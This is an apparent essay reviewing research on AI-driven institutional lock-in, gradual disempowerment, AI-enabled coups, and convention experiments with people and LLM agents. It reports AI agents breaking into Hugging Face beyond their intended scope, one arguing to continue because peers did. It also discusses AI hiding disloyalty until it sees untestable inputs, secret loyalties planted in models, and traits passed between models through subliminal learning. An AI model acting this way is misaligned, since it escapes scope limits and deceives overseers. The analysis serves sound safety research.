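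Odd traits are better evidence of a model's history than useful ones, just as a useless tailbone is good evidence of ancestry. *Why do we need social singularity?*, by the philosopher Petr Jedlička, mentions reports that some Chinese models refuse politically sensitive questions in line with Chinese content rules, and that Elon Musk and his company xAI have described their chatbot Grok as "anti-woke". Commercial pressure alone would be unlikely to produce either trait. Jedlička calls such early choices "foundational imprints" and suggests that later models may inherit them. Somebody imposed both of these traits deliberately, though, and an incentive that nobody wrote down is much harder to trace.

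Edelman and colleagues propose "full-stack alignment", which means simultaneously aligning AI systems and the institutions around them with what people value. To do this they want "thick models of value", which would separate a person's values from cravings and passing tastes and record the reasons for those values. They describe this work as still mostly theoretical. It also addresses how to measure what people value more directly than the incentive to act on it. A company that knew exactly how little its users valued scrolling would still make money from it, so the way it earns revenue would have to change too.

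### When existing preferences hold a bad system in place

AI that follows people's preferences could entrench a bad institution even if it measured those preferences perfectly. Kazeev and Phan argue that values and institutions form a joint equilibrium, in which each makes the other sensible. One of their examples is *wasta*, the use of personal connections to get jobs and services in parts of the Middle East. In survey data they cite, roughly nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that getting a job this way was at least quite common. In Iraq and Lebanon, fewer than half said that taking a bribe at work was never justifiable. In Europe, 68% agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services.

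Kazeev and Phan regard such attitudes as rational adaptations to unfair institutions, and think this is why AI should not absorb them. An assistant that helps each job applicant make the most of her connections serves her well, but it also helps keep *wasta* going. She may detest the practice, but like a driver who would prefer the other side of the road, she gains nothing by switching alone. The problem then comes less from her values than from the assistant serving each person separately.

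As a remedy, Kazeev and Phan propose training AI to be competent within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, whatever the local majority prefers. Such an assistant would refuse to help arrange a bribe, even where everyone pays bribes. But they offer no experiment to show that AI assistants strengthen corrupt practices, and people's values may do less to sustain those practices than they suppose. New York's crackdown on diplomats' parking, for example, worked without first changing the diplomats' values.

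### Did institutions serve people because they needed them?

Kulveit and colleagues admit that states have seized property and revoked rights while still depending on human labour. Slavery is perhaps the hardest case for their premise. Plantation owners depended completely on the labour of enslaved people, which gave them a reason to keep those people alive and a stronger reason to deny them freedom. Being needed helps people mainly when they can withhold their work, taxes or military service. They have bargaining power only where they can do this, and AI threatens that power.

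Good treatment might also outlast the need that produced it, as Richmond outlasted the river trade. Norway was a democracy when it struck oil and has remained one. The Gulf monarchies were not democracies before the oil money, so their record is little evidence of whether established rights would survive. But Norway still taxes and employs its citizens, and no state has ever been able to do without people altogether. One early reader of Kulveit and colleagues asked for more concrete scenarios and more evidence of the kind they give on rentier states. That is a fair request, though there is no exact historical precedent.

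If institutions were never well aligned, the argument's first premise is false, but the outlook is no more comforting. People would have less to lose, and AI would follow bad incentives from the start.

### Would loyal AI warn people in time?

In rough notes titled *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Tom Davidson objects that the process would stop before it reached everyone. People would lose their wages, but some would still own companies and other assets, and AI could invest on their behalf. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, competition from new AI systems may drive those wages down to subsistence, and governments could tax whatever remained. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could also ask a truthful AI whether their current course would cost them their power, and a group that small could probably agree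 to change it.

Davidson concludes that the convincing versions of the story either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either of those outcomes. He also thinks that handing decisions to aligned AI could be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent.

Warning people about a collective problem does not solve it. In the discussion of the post *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a member of the team behind the original paper wrote that even fully aligned personal AI representatives would not necessarily solve important collective action problems in people's favour. An AI could tell every job applicant in Lebanon that *wasta*, the use of personal connections, is ruining the country, and each applicant would still need connections to get a government job. Davidson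 relies on only a few parties having to cooperate, which may be true of heads of government but is not true of a few billion former workers.

Ownership may also protect people less than he suggests. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Once AI has taken the jobs, people who lose their savings can no longer go back to work, so they depend much more on the state's willingness to protect their property.

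Davidson also builds a stronger version of the paper's argument. He imagines about twenty frontier AI companies in several rival blocs, with hundreds of other firms selling products based on their models. Customers come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant dangers, and they adopt beliefs that justify handing over more control. Truthful AI remains on sale, but most people ignore its warnings. Those who listen tend to use AI less and start fewer AI companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI in practice, raises the related worry that teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone even if the AI had distorted the values in their work.

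These objections weaken the claim that all of humanity would lose power much more than the claim that most people would. A small ruling group with automated police might be just as hard to remove. Davidson adds that people can deal with the problem as it emerges, when they will understand it better and have powerful AI to help. That is less reassuring if wages rise before they collapse, because workers would then have lost much of their leverage by the time the clearest sign of trouble appeared.

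### Missing resistance

Jedlička argues that gradual scenarios leave out most of what people do when a technology threatens them. In these scenarios, every feedback loop makes matters worse, there is hardly any organised opposition, and AI spreads at much the same pace everywhere. But workers have resisted new technology before. English textile workers smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled and may be better placed to organise. Europe, China and the United States also regulate AI differently, so Kulveit and colleagues give too little argument for an outcome that is "global and permanent".

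They do address resistance, arguing that AI surveillance could let a state stop unrest before it starts and that competition would punish countries that held back. But they don't explain how the world gets from today's strikes to that point, and the critique is right to press them on it. The Luddites are an awkward example for the critics, though, because they failed to stop the machines. Opposition to AI can also mobilise its supporters. Jedlička expects that people whose livelihoods depend on AI companies could form a powerful bloc in favour of expansion.

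He uses "social singularity" to mean a break in social life caused by people expecting very advanced AI, possibly before it exists. Workers, voters and soldiers who act on that expectation do so while institutions still need them, so the case for irreversibility is strong only if they wait until they are no longer needed.

### Corporations as a model of misaligned AI

If an AI harms people by doing what a company wants, the problem seems to be the company. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that the danger may lie in capitalism. It cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who predicts that the wealthy will replace their workers with AI and blames "the capitalist system", not the technology. Kulveit and colleagues cite Leggett, who describes corporations as "machines that enforce a singleness of purpose". Leggett observes that American corporations have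 a right to political speech but lack the conscience that restrains a human speaker, and that where regulation is weak, the law may even oblige a corporation to do harm for its shareholders' benefit.

The comparison between corporations and AI helps to explain how an organisation can, without malice, pursue a target further than any of its members would like. But a corporation consists of people, who can leak a memo, work slowly or resign. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that this human element is much of what keeps institutions tolerable. If so, the record of ordinary corporations may understate what a company without staff would do. A company also can't copy its best employee a thousand times, as it could copy an AI. Courts can fine or dissolve a corporation, and anyone can read its accounts, whereas engineers cannot yet reliably read an AI's goals.

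The comparison also conflates two failures. A recommendation model that maximises engagement is obeying its owner, but the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026 were not. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) recounts that one agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope and argued for continuing, partly because its peers were doing it. Better corporate incentives might have led to more careful testing, but would not by themselves have made the agents obey.

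An experiment that Großmann describes gives the analogy some support. Shen and colleagues compared individual AI agents with organisations of several agents, using models trained to follow the constitution that sets out principles for the behaviour of Anthropic's model Claude. The organisations achieved business goals more effectively but did worse on ethical criteria. Großmann cautions that the study did not establish that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. Even so, it suggests that a company that replaced its whole staff with AI agents that behave fairly well individually could still behave worse than any one of them.

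## The argument that advanced AI could make an institution permanent

Many rulers have wanted their institutions to last forever, but they usually fail. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, lasted twelve years. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman examine why these projects fail and argue that AGI could remove most of the reasons. They worry that somebody with the right tools could deliberately keep an institution unchanged, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry that institutions will drift away from human interests without anyone planning it.

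### Why institutions have decayed

Rulers die, and their successors often hold different views. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But Anders Sandberg's analysis of dictators found that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power only about four years longer, presumably because rivals remove most of them before they die of old age.

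Rebellions often succeed because soldiers or police join in or stand aside. Outsiders also bring regimes down, as the Spanish and their native allies did to the Aztec empire when it was about a century old. Outsiders can do this without invading. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were so obviously richer and happier. New technology can also favour new values, as the printing press did by helping to spread Protestantism.

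An AGI system would not age, loyal machines would not join a mutiny, and a world government would have no foreign rivals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that past collapses are therefore weak evidence about an institution without these vulnerabilities. They don't claim that their list of causes of collapse is complete, so removing all of them would not guarantee permanence.

### Storing values without loss

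A written constitution can outlast its authors, but it doesn't cover questions they never considered. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. With AGI, founders could also leave behind a digital emulation of a human brain, or an AI that had spent a long time asking them how they would decide hard cases. Later officials could run either one and ask it new questions.

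Keeping such a file intact is the strongest part of the argument. Engineers can store several copies and repair any damaged one from the rest. As long as errors strike the copies independently, the chance of damage to most of them falls exponentially with the number of copies. If there are copies on every continent, only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate campaign could destroy them all. Calculations can be protected in a similar way, by having several machines perform each step and using the most common answer in the next one. A calculation of *w* steps then needs roughly *w* × log *w* operations, which is feasible even when *w* is very large.

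The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk that a natural disaster will destroy humanity, or end civilisation for good, at about 1 in 10,000 this century. If that risk never changed, civilisation would have about a 37% chance of surviving natural disasters for a million years. An institution run by AI should have a better chance. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust, which blocks sunlight and kills crops, but machines could run on nuclear power until the dust settled.

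### Handing the work to AGI

Someone must still carry out the stored instructions, and human officials have their own ambitions. AGI could instead do every job the institution needs, from commanding troops to generating electricity.

For this to work, engineers must be able to align AI with the institution's goals. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, write that there is no widely accepted way to do this for advanced systems. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman agree that the problem is unsolved, but they argue that lock-in requires only an easier version of it, because AI of roughly human ability would be enough. A dominant institution could also ban rival systems, so its own AI would not have to be fast or cheap, and engineers could spend years studying a single model. The AI's values would not have to match the founders' exactly, either. For example,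 a system built to prevent the use of weapons of mass destruction could misjudge some unusual cases and still do its job.

That is a good answer only if the institution has already beaten its rivals. An institution that is still competing would fall behind if it relied on slow, expensive AI, and it may have to build its first automated army from systems that nobody fully understands.

Testing would catch some disloyal systems, but not necessarily all. An AI that secretly disagreed with its makers could behave well until it saw something its testers could not produce, such as the prime factors of a number too large for them to factor. The institution could closely supervise the AI whenever such an input appeared, or read the system's internal computations for signs of disloyalty. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that an institution willing to make large sacrifices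 could eventually make its AGI transparent enough to detect disloyalty this way.

If alignment turns out to be too hard, this kind of lock-in fails, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect misaligned systems to end up ruling the world if people keep building more capable AI anyway.

### Resets, fresh copies and votes

An AI that starts out loyal might not stay loyal. Error correction repairs damaged data, but it doesn't stop an AI from reading something new, reasoning correctly about it and changing its view. People's values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, which is partly why experience can alter them, and the same could be true of AGI.

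An institution could limit this drift by frequently resetting its AI workers to a version it had already tested. In jobs that need long experience, more recently reset systems could supervise the experienced ones. For an important decision, the institution could start several copies of the original AI, brief each one differently, and have them debate and vote.

Suppose that five copies vote, and that each has a 10% chance of having drifted, independently of the others. Three or more must drift to form a majority, and the probability of that is:

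10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.86%

Voting among five copies cuts the risk from 10% to less than 1%, which is still too high for an institution meant to last. Over a hundred such votes, with fresh copies each time, there is about a 58% chance that a drifted majority decides at least one. With fifteen copies per vote, that chance falls to about 0.3%.

But if all the copies share a flaw that has a 10% chance of making them drift together, the risk stays at 10% however many of them vote. If there is even a 1% chance that some argument would sway every copy, voting can't reduce the risk below 1%.

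Copies of one AI are unlikely to be independent of one another, because they have had the same training and probably have the same blind spots. Resetting them to the same saved version makes them more alike. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recommend using votes among copies only to guard against drift that is effectively random. For drift that the copies share, they suggest that copies that have learned less should check the conclusions of copies that have learned more. If the checkers keep objecting, the institution could keep all its AI away from the idea that caused the problem. In the extreme, it could halt philosophy, or technological progress in general.

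A change in the world can also expose a gap in the founders' instructions. For example, an AI might have the task of preserving democracy in a society that has just given political rights to digital minds. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that one vote per AI would give most of the power to whichever AI copied itself fastest. If the founders never considered voters who can copy themselves, every guardian of their constitution inherits the same gap, and the guardians can vote on what to do but have no decision by the founders to recover.

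A good argument might also change all the copies' minds. If there are moral truths that careful thinkers tend to discover, institutions that start with very different values could end up with similar ones. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that this would seriously limit their claim, because a wide variety of values could then last only in institutions that refused to investigate some philosophical questions. They hope few institutions would do this. The objection is a good reason for optimism about open-minded institutions, but a regime that fears being argued out of its values could simply refuse to investigate those questions.

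### Defending a dominant position

The last part of the argument concerns an institution that already has uncontested military and economic power. To keep that power, the institution would have to stop anyone from building weapons that could threaten it or leaving for space to found a rival. It might also need to suppress some ideas, though less than past dictatorships did, because its essential supporters would be machines.

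In the most extreme form of surveillance, one AI would watch each person all the time. In 2022, computing power that probably matched or exceeded a human brain's rented for about $10 an hour. At that price, watching one person for a year would cost about $88,000, and watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion, roughly seven times world economic output. But the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 every decade, which would reduce the total to about $2.3 trillion after ten years at the fastest rate, or about $19 trillion after twenty years at the slowest. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also expect AGI to make the world much richer, and they think far less surveillance would probably be enough.

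Their main uncertainty is about hacking. Somebody might find an attack that causes worldwide damage precisely because one institution controls so much.

The bigger assumption is that one institution becomes dominant. No state has ever governed the whole world. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that a world government has been technologically feasible for only a short time, so its absence so far is weak evidence about the future. That's fair, but it isn't a reason to expect a world government. If several powers of similar strength remain, any of them could still lose a war, as Hitler's Germany did.

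### How someone could become dominant

One route to a permanent institution begins with a coup. MacAskill's essay series *Better Futures* (2025), which includes *Persistent Path-Dependence*, summarises work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on how a small group could use AI to seize power. They identify three dangers. Developers could make AI systems loyal to a particular leader instead of to an institution. Someone could give the systems secret loyalties that nobody else can detect. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI unusually good at strategy, cyberwarfare or weapons development.

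MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the plotters could be insiders at the company that builds the military's AI, or an elected government that wants to stay in office. With automated soldiers and police, the plotters would need few human supporters.

A successful coup gives the plotters one country, which may be a long way from dominating the world. Very fast economic growth could make that country dominant. If two countries follow the same growth curve and one is slightly ahead, the ratio between their economies stays the same when growth is constant but widens when growth keeps accelerating. In a toy example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, the leader's economy goes from about 20 times the size of the follower's to about 150 times in one unit of time. Nothing comparable has happened between real countries, and the example assumes that the follower can't copy the leader's technology.

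MacAskill suggests several fairly ordinary precautions against coups: requiring AI to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, buying military AI from more than one provider, and limiting what even senior executives can do with their company's systems. A government has to put these in place beforehand, since plotters who already control the army can ignore them.

### Immortal rulers and designed successors

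In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill restates the argument as a plan for a dominant power that wants to make a constitution permanent. The power would train an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, give the AGI authority over the automated army and police, and store copies of it in many places. It would periodically reload the original to check that the working systems had not drifted. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could call up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant.

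Two rival powers could use the same method to enforce a treaty, provided each could verify that the other's military AI was bound by it. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that such a treaty could persist even if both sides came to regret it. This risk is one reason MacAskill would make new global arrangements explicitly temporary.

He also describes ways for values to persist without a constitution. If Stalin could have uploaded his mind in the 1950s, or trained an AI to imitate him closely, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Biological immortality would also keep the same people in power, though they could still change their minds.

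Rulers who do die could design their successors. Most future minds will probably be AI, and whoever builds them will choose their preferences. Parents might eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. MacAskill thinks people in a future dictatorship would probably support it sincerely, because someone would have designed them to, so the regime would not need to watch them. In democracies too, if moral progress depends partly on young people disagreeing with their parents, a generation that designs its children to agree with it may end that progress without meaning to.

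People might also redesign themselves. A religious believer could make it impossible for any evidence to shake their faith. Others might give in to social pressure and do the same with their political convictions.

MacAskill's final mechanism is defence-dominance: if territory is much easier to hold than to conquer, whoever gets it first may keep it. This doesn't require a single ruler. He thinks defence is more likely than not to have this advantage in star systems, because an attacker would have to cross enormous distances in plain view. He accepts that defence-dominance alone would not be lock-in, since ideas could still spread between territories that nobody can conquer.

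Most of these technologies do not exist yet. Designing successors is the closest to current practice, because AI companies already try to choose the character of the models they train. They do it imperfectly, and they can still retrain or withdraw a model.

### Lock-in escape velocity

Leaders wouldn't need all of this at once if they reached MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity", where each period in power helps them secure a longer one. The name comes from "longevity escape velocity", the point at which life expectancy rises faster than people age. Someone who reaches that point can expect to live indefinitely, even before anyone has invented a cure for ageing.

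MacAskill also gives the mathematical condition. Let *h*(*t*) be the rate at which a regime risks losing power at time *t*. The probability that it still holds power at time *T* is:

S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt)

The regime has some chance of lasting forever only if the risk, added up over all future time, is finite. For that, the risk must fall faster than 1/*t*, where *t* is the regime's age, so it must more than halve each time the regime's age doubles.

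The table compares three imaginary regimes. Each has survived for 10 years and then faces a risk of 1% a year.

| What happens to the yearly risk after year 10 | Still in power at year 100 | At year 1,000 | At year 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays at 1% | 41% | 0.005% | practically 0% |
| It halves each time the regime's age doubles | 79% | 63% | 32% |
| It falls to a quarter each time the regime's age doubles | 91% | 91% | 90% |

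The regime in the bottom row faces nearly all its danger early. If it survives its first century, it will probably survive indefinitely. Anyone who wants to remove it has to act while it still looks like an ordinary, fairly insecure government.

But the institution's leaders would have to keep reducing every source of risk, including the ones they haven't thought of. Suppose they eliminate every danger except one, perhaps a flaw that all their AI systems share, which has a 1 in 100,000 chance of bringing down the institution each year. The institution would have a 99% chance of lasting another thousand years, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting a million. Permanence therefore looks very hard to achieve, and much harder than a few extra centuries of bad government.

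### From possible to likely

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that lock-in is feasible, a much weaker claim than that it will happen. They are most confident that an institution could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so by stagnating. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, leaving aside interference from aliens. They are less sure about aligning AI and preventing drift than about storing information or defending a dominant position.

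Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give reasons why people might take steps towards building an institution whose goals they could not later change, though they acknowledge that perhaps hardly anyone would build one. Many groups would like to make sure that certain catastrophes never happen. And if AGI speeds up technological and political change, rulers who only want to stay safe for the rest of their lives may need a far more stable government than any that exists today. Once they have built it, making it last longer could take little extra effort.

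Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also argue that if society has some fixed chance of entering a stable state each year, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. At 0.1% a year, the chance reaches 63% within a thousand years. But people could pass laws that reduce the yearly chance. The three would answer that if those laws kept it low forever, the laws themselves would be a form of stability. That seems right, but it makes the conclusion much less alarming, because a lasting ban on dictatorship would then count as stability just as a lasting dictatorship would.

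MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking power from people. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes spread. If the long-run future were either good or bad, with even odds, events this century would remove a third of the variance by shifting those odds to about 79 to 21 in either direction. His estimate would therefore be compatible with a future that is still quite open in 2100.

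MacAskill gives reasons for the estimate but no calculation. When he wrote, the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of AGI, on one definition, at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. He thinks it more likely than not that advanced AI would then cause explosive technological and industrial growth, and he expects one country or alliance to pull far ahead of the rest. Its leaders would have new tools for keeping power and would live longer. He also notes that rulers have often tried to entrench themselves, as in the medieval crusades against heretics and Stalin's purges.

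The history is good evidence that some people will try, but much weaker evidence that they will succeed, since most of the regimes he lists eventually lost power or changed their policies. The estimate depends mainly on AI making success more likely than it was for those regimes, and a reader who doubts that one power will pull far ahead should probably choose a smaller number.

### Whether the effects would wash out

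A common objection is that nothing people do now will predictably change the very distant future, because later events will swamp its effects. Schwitzgebel, in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, argues that we can't be justified in believing that any available action will have a non-negligible good effect a billion or more years from now. One of his reasons is that stories about the far future are too easy to invent.

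Schwitzgebel gives a deliberately outrageous example in which a nuclear war has a 5% chance of killing everyone, but otherwise frightens the survivors into reducing the risk of extinction from 2% to 1.9% per century. The war would raise humanity's chance of surviving 10,000 years from 13.3% to 14.0%, so by this reasoning we ought to start it. Schwitzgebel doesn't believe this. He objects that we have no good way of telling such stories from more respectable ones.

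MacAskill replies that constant change in the past doesn't show that change will continue, just as a roulette ball bounces around unpredictably and then settles in one slot. He also thinks the objection undermines the exception some people make for preventing extinction. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Anyone who prefers human survival on long-term grounds is therefore already judging which distant civilisation would be better.

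The effects of most events scatter over time, but if Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are right about what AGI makes feasible, the goals of an institution that detects and corrects its own drift would persist. Schwitzgebel's doubt is a stronger objection to the idea that we can work out what to do about such an institution today. We might know that some constitution will last and still have no idea which clause will matter in a million years, or whether it will do good or harm. We can guess better over a few centuries, and Schwitzgebel himself supports spending resources on that period.

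### Where reversal would stop being possible

People can ignore a constitution stored in an AI, so storing it there doesn't prevent them from changing course. Letting AI do most of the work makes change harder, but people can still take jobs back while they have the skills and authority.

The public can no longer force a change when AI takes over the work of the army and police and obeys only the rulers. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that people could still have some power, since the institution could prevent revolutions but abide by election results. Whether people can reverse anything then depends on what the founders chose to allow.

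The rulers can still change course at that point. A dictator might give up power, for example. They lose that option if they order the AI to enforce the original rules even against their own later commands, and it does so reliably. Outsiders could also intervene, unless no other power is strong enough. Reversal becomes close to impossible only when the public, the rulers and outsiders have all lost the ability to intervene. Even then, a flaw shared by all the AI systems could bring the institution down.

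An institution may become permanent gradually rather than on a single day. MacAskill thinks the point of no return could come even before the technologies that would make an institution permanent exist, if some group already has a lead that will probably be enough to make its position permanent. People could still stop that group in principle, but they might not recognise the danger in time. Automated forces are easier to recognise than such a lead, and a legislature can decide who commands them and who can switch them off before the government buys them in large numbers.

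## Experiments on how groups keep and drop conventions

The means to make an institution permanent don't exist yet, but researchers can already test how groups of people or AI systems keep a convention as members come and go, and what makes them drop it. The conventions in these experiments are trivial, such as a name for a face in a photograph, so researchers can start many groups from the same point and change one thing at a time. They can't do that with the history of the AI industry.

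### Planted norms and new members

In 1961 Jacobs and Campbell asked small groups in a dark room to estimate how far a point of light had moved. The light was fixed, but a lone light in darkness seems to drift, and people left to themselves estimated that it moved about 4 inches. In the strongest version, the first group had one real participant and three confederates, who said 15 or 16 inches. After each round of estimates, or "generation", a new participant replaced one confederate. Once the confederates had gone, newcomers replaced the earlier participants one at a time.

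The planted norm outlasted the confederates by several generations, so people were passing on an exaggeration to newcomers who had never met the confederates. But MacNeil and Sherif (1976) recount in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness* that the norm declined sharply in every version of the experiment. Jacobs and Campbell had expected their strongest version to produce a norm that would last without visible loss. They attributed the decline to each newcomer guessing a little lower than the people they had learned from.

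MacNeil and Sherif suspected that 15 inches was too far-fetched. They repeated the experiment with teenage boys, planting a norm of 9 to 15 inches in some groups and 15 to 21 inches in others. In the first generation without confederates, 91% of estimates in the groups with the milder norm fell within the planted range, compared with 63% in the groups with the extreme norm. By the fourth generation the figures were 72% and 5%, and by the eighth they were 27% and 2%.

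The extreme norm collapsed so fast that by the fourth generation its groups gave lower estimates (a median of 7.7 inches) than the groups with the milder norm (9.5 inches). If all newcomers had mixed what they heard with what they saw in the same proportions, the groups that started higher would have stayed higher. People seem instead to discount a tradition more heavily the further it is from what they can see, though with only two groups per norm, this reversal could be due to chance.

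MacNeil and Sherif also describe a 1971 experiment by Weick and Gilfillan in which an arbitrary choice did last. Three players, who could not talk to one another, each named a number from 0 to 10, and the three numbers had to add up to a target. At least 25 procedures for choosing the numbers would work. Weick and Gilfillan assigned some groups an easy procedure and others a complicated one, then replaced the players one at a time over 11 generations. By the fourth generation, the groups with complicated procedures had switched to easier ones, even though the experimenters taught each newcomer the group's rule. The easy procedures survived to the end. Others were just as easy, but a player who switched alone would have made the group miss its target.

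### Eight versions of one music market

In Arthur's model of competing technologies, the same market, run again, could produce a different winner. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, tested a similar idea with 14,341 people, most of them recruited through a website for teenagers. They could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song, with every count starting at zero.

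In all eight worlds, the popular songs took a larger share of downloads than among people who chose independently. The winners also differed more between worlds than between groups of independent choosers. Both effects grew in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid. Quality, measured by a song's popularity among the independent choosers, still mattered. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Salganik and Watts (2009) found much the same with 2,930 participants whose backgrounds and tastes were quite different.

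Early popularity therefore helps determine which songs win, within limits set by quality. Participants gained nothing by downloading the same songs as other people, so even a weak signal about what others like can sustain a lead. Salganik and colleagues expect the effect to be stronger in real markets, where advertising and reviews add to it. Their experiments are good evidence that history can affect which option wins. They are much weaker evidence about how hard it is to leave that option later, because each participant took part only once and the researchers did not try to displace a winning song.

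### How large a minority has to be

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tried to dislodge an established convention. They put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired people at random and showed both members of a pair the same face. The pair earned money if both typed the same name for it and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name.

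In five groups the confederates made up less than 25% of the group, and they failed every time. On average, only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups the confederates made up 25% to 31% of the group, and 72% to 100% of the others switched. In one pair of groups, one extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

The sharp threshold follows from how people choose. Centola and colleagues could predict 80% of choices by assuming that people used whichever name would have earned them the most over roughly their last 12 rounds. Suppose that 15% of a group is committed to the new name and everyone else still uses the old one. The chance that a person has met the new name in more than half of their last 12 rounds, and so switches to it, is about 1 in 1,500. If 25% of the group is committed, the chance is about 1 in 70. Each person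 who switches makes the next switch more likely, because they now use the new name too. If too few members are committed, people who switch meet the old name again and change back before enough others have joined them.

Centola and colleagues warn that the 25% threshold is not universal. In their model, the threshold rises with the length of people's memories, though it stays well below half even for people who remember more than a hundred rounds. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied a norm that people gradually came to dislike, and argue that pressure to conform creates thresholds for harmful norms as well. A group can therefore keep a norm that many of its members want to drop.

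### Naming games between AI agents

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran a similar game with AI agents, usually 24 copies of one language model. Each agent picked a letter, gaining 100 points if its partner picked the same one and losing 50 if not. Its instructions included a record of its last five rounds but did not mention a wider group. Groups of each of the four models tested still came to agree on a single letter out of ten.

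When the only options were Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents chose almost evenly in their first round, yet all 40 groups ended up with M. The bias came from how the agents responded to failure, so testing one agent at the start of a game would not reveal it. Agents that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, while those that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time.

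Ashery and colleagues then added agents that never changed their letter. The table shows how many of these agents it took to overturn an agreement on each letter.

| Model | To overturn Q, the weaker convention | To overturn M, the stronger convention |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 11 of 24 (46%) | 16 of 24 (67%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 1 of 48 (2%) | 6 of 48 (12.5%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 of 24 | 10 of 24 (42%) |
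| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |

Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q without any committed agents, while groups of Llama 2 agents gave up M only when two-thirds of the agents were against it, so an average of these figures would be meaningless.

Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) extended this work to as many as 100,000 agents in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, though still with older models such as GPT-4o. They simulated the agents using each model's measured choice probabilities, and each agent interacted only with its neighbours in a network. In the most uneven network, where a few hubs had far more connections than everyone else, the median threshold was about 3% when the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16% when they were scattered at random and 35% when they had the fewest connections. Someone who wants to change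 a convention may therefore gain more from a few well-connected allies than from many poorly connected ones.

Passaro and colleagues also found that in 40 of 42 combinations of model and word pair, the same word won most runs regardless of the network or the number of agents. This is lock-in with very little path dependence. If somebody erased the agents' memories or replaced them with fresh copies of the same model, the group would probably reach the same convention again. Two such groups would resemble each other because they share a model, even if they had never been in contact.

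Some researchers doubt this whole method. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites assessments that language models behave inconsistently in social simulations. These assessments are a good reason not to treat the thresholds as predictions about people, but a weaker reason not to treat them as facts about AI agents, which is how Ashery and colleagues present them.

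### Traits that pass from model to model

In the naming game, a convention exists only in the agents' records of recent rounds. Training can also store a trait in a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that this can happen even when the training data seems unrelated to the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set-up for subliminal learning experiments. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything else and train a "student" model on the rest. The student is then often more likely to name the cat when asked for its favourite animal. To check whether this preference came from the teacher, researchers compare the student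 with a control student trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction. The task itself would not produce the preference, because loving cats does not help a model continue a list of numbers.

Cloud and colleagues found that the effect depended on the teacher and student having been further trained from the same base model. Their explanation is that models with the same starting weights respond to training in matching ways. When the student learns to imitate any of the teacher's output, its weights move towards the teacher's, so it also acquires the teacher's love of cats.

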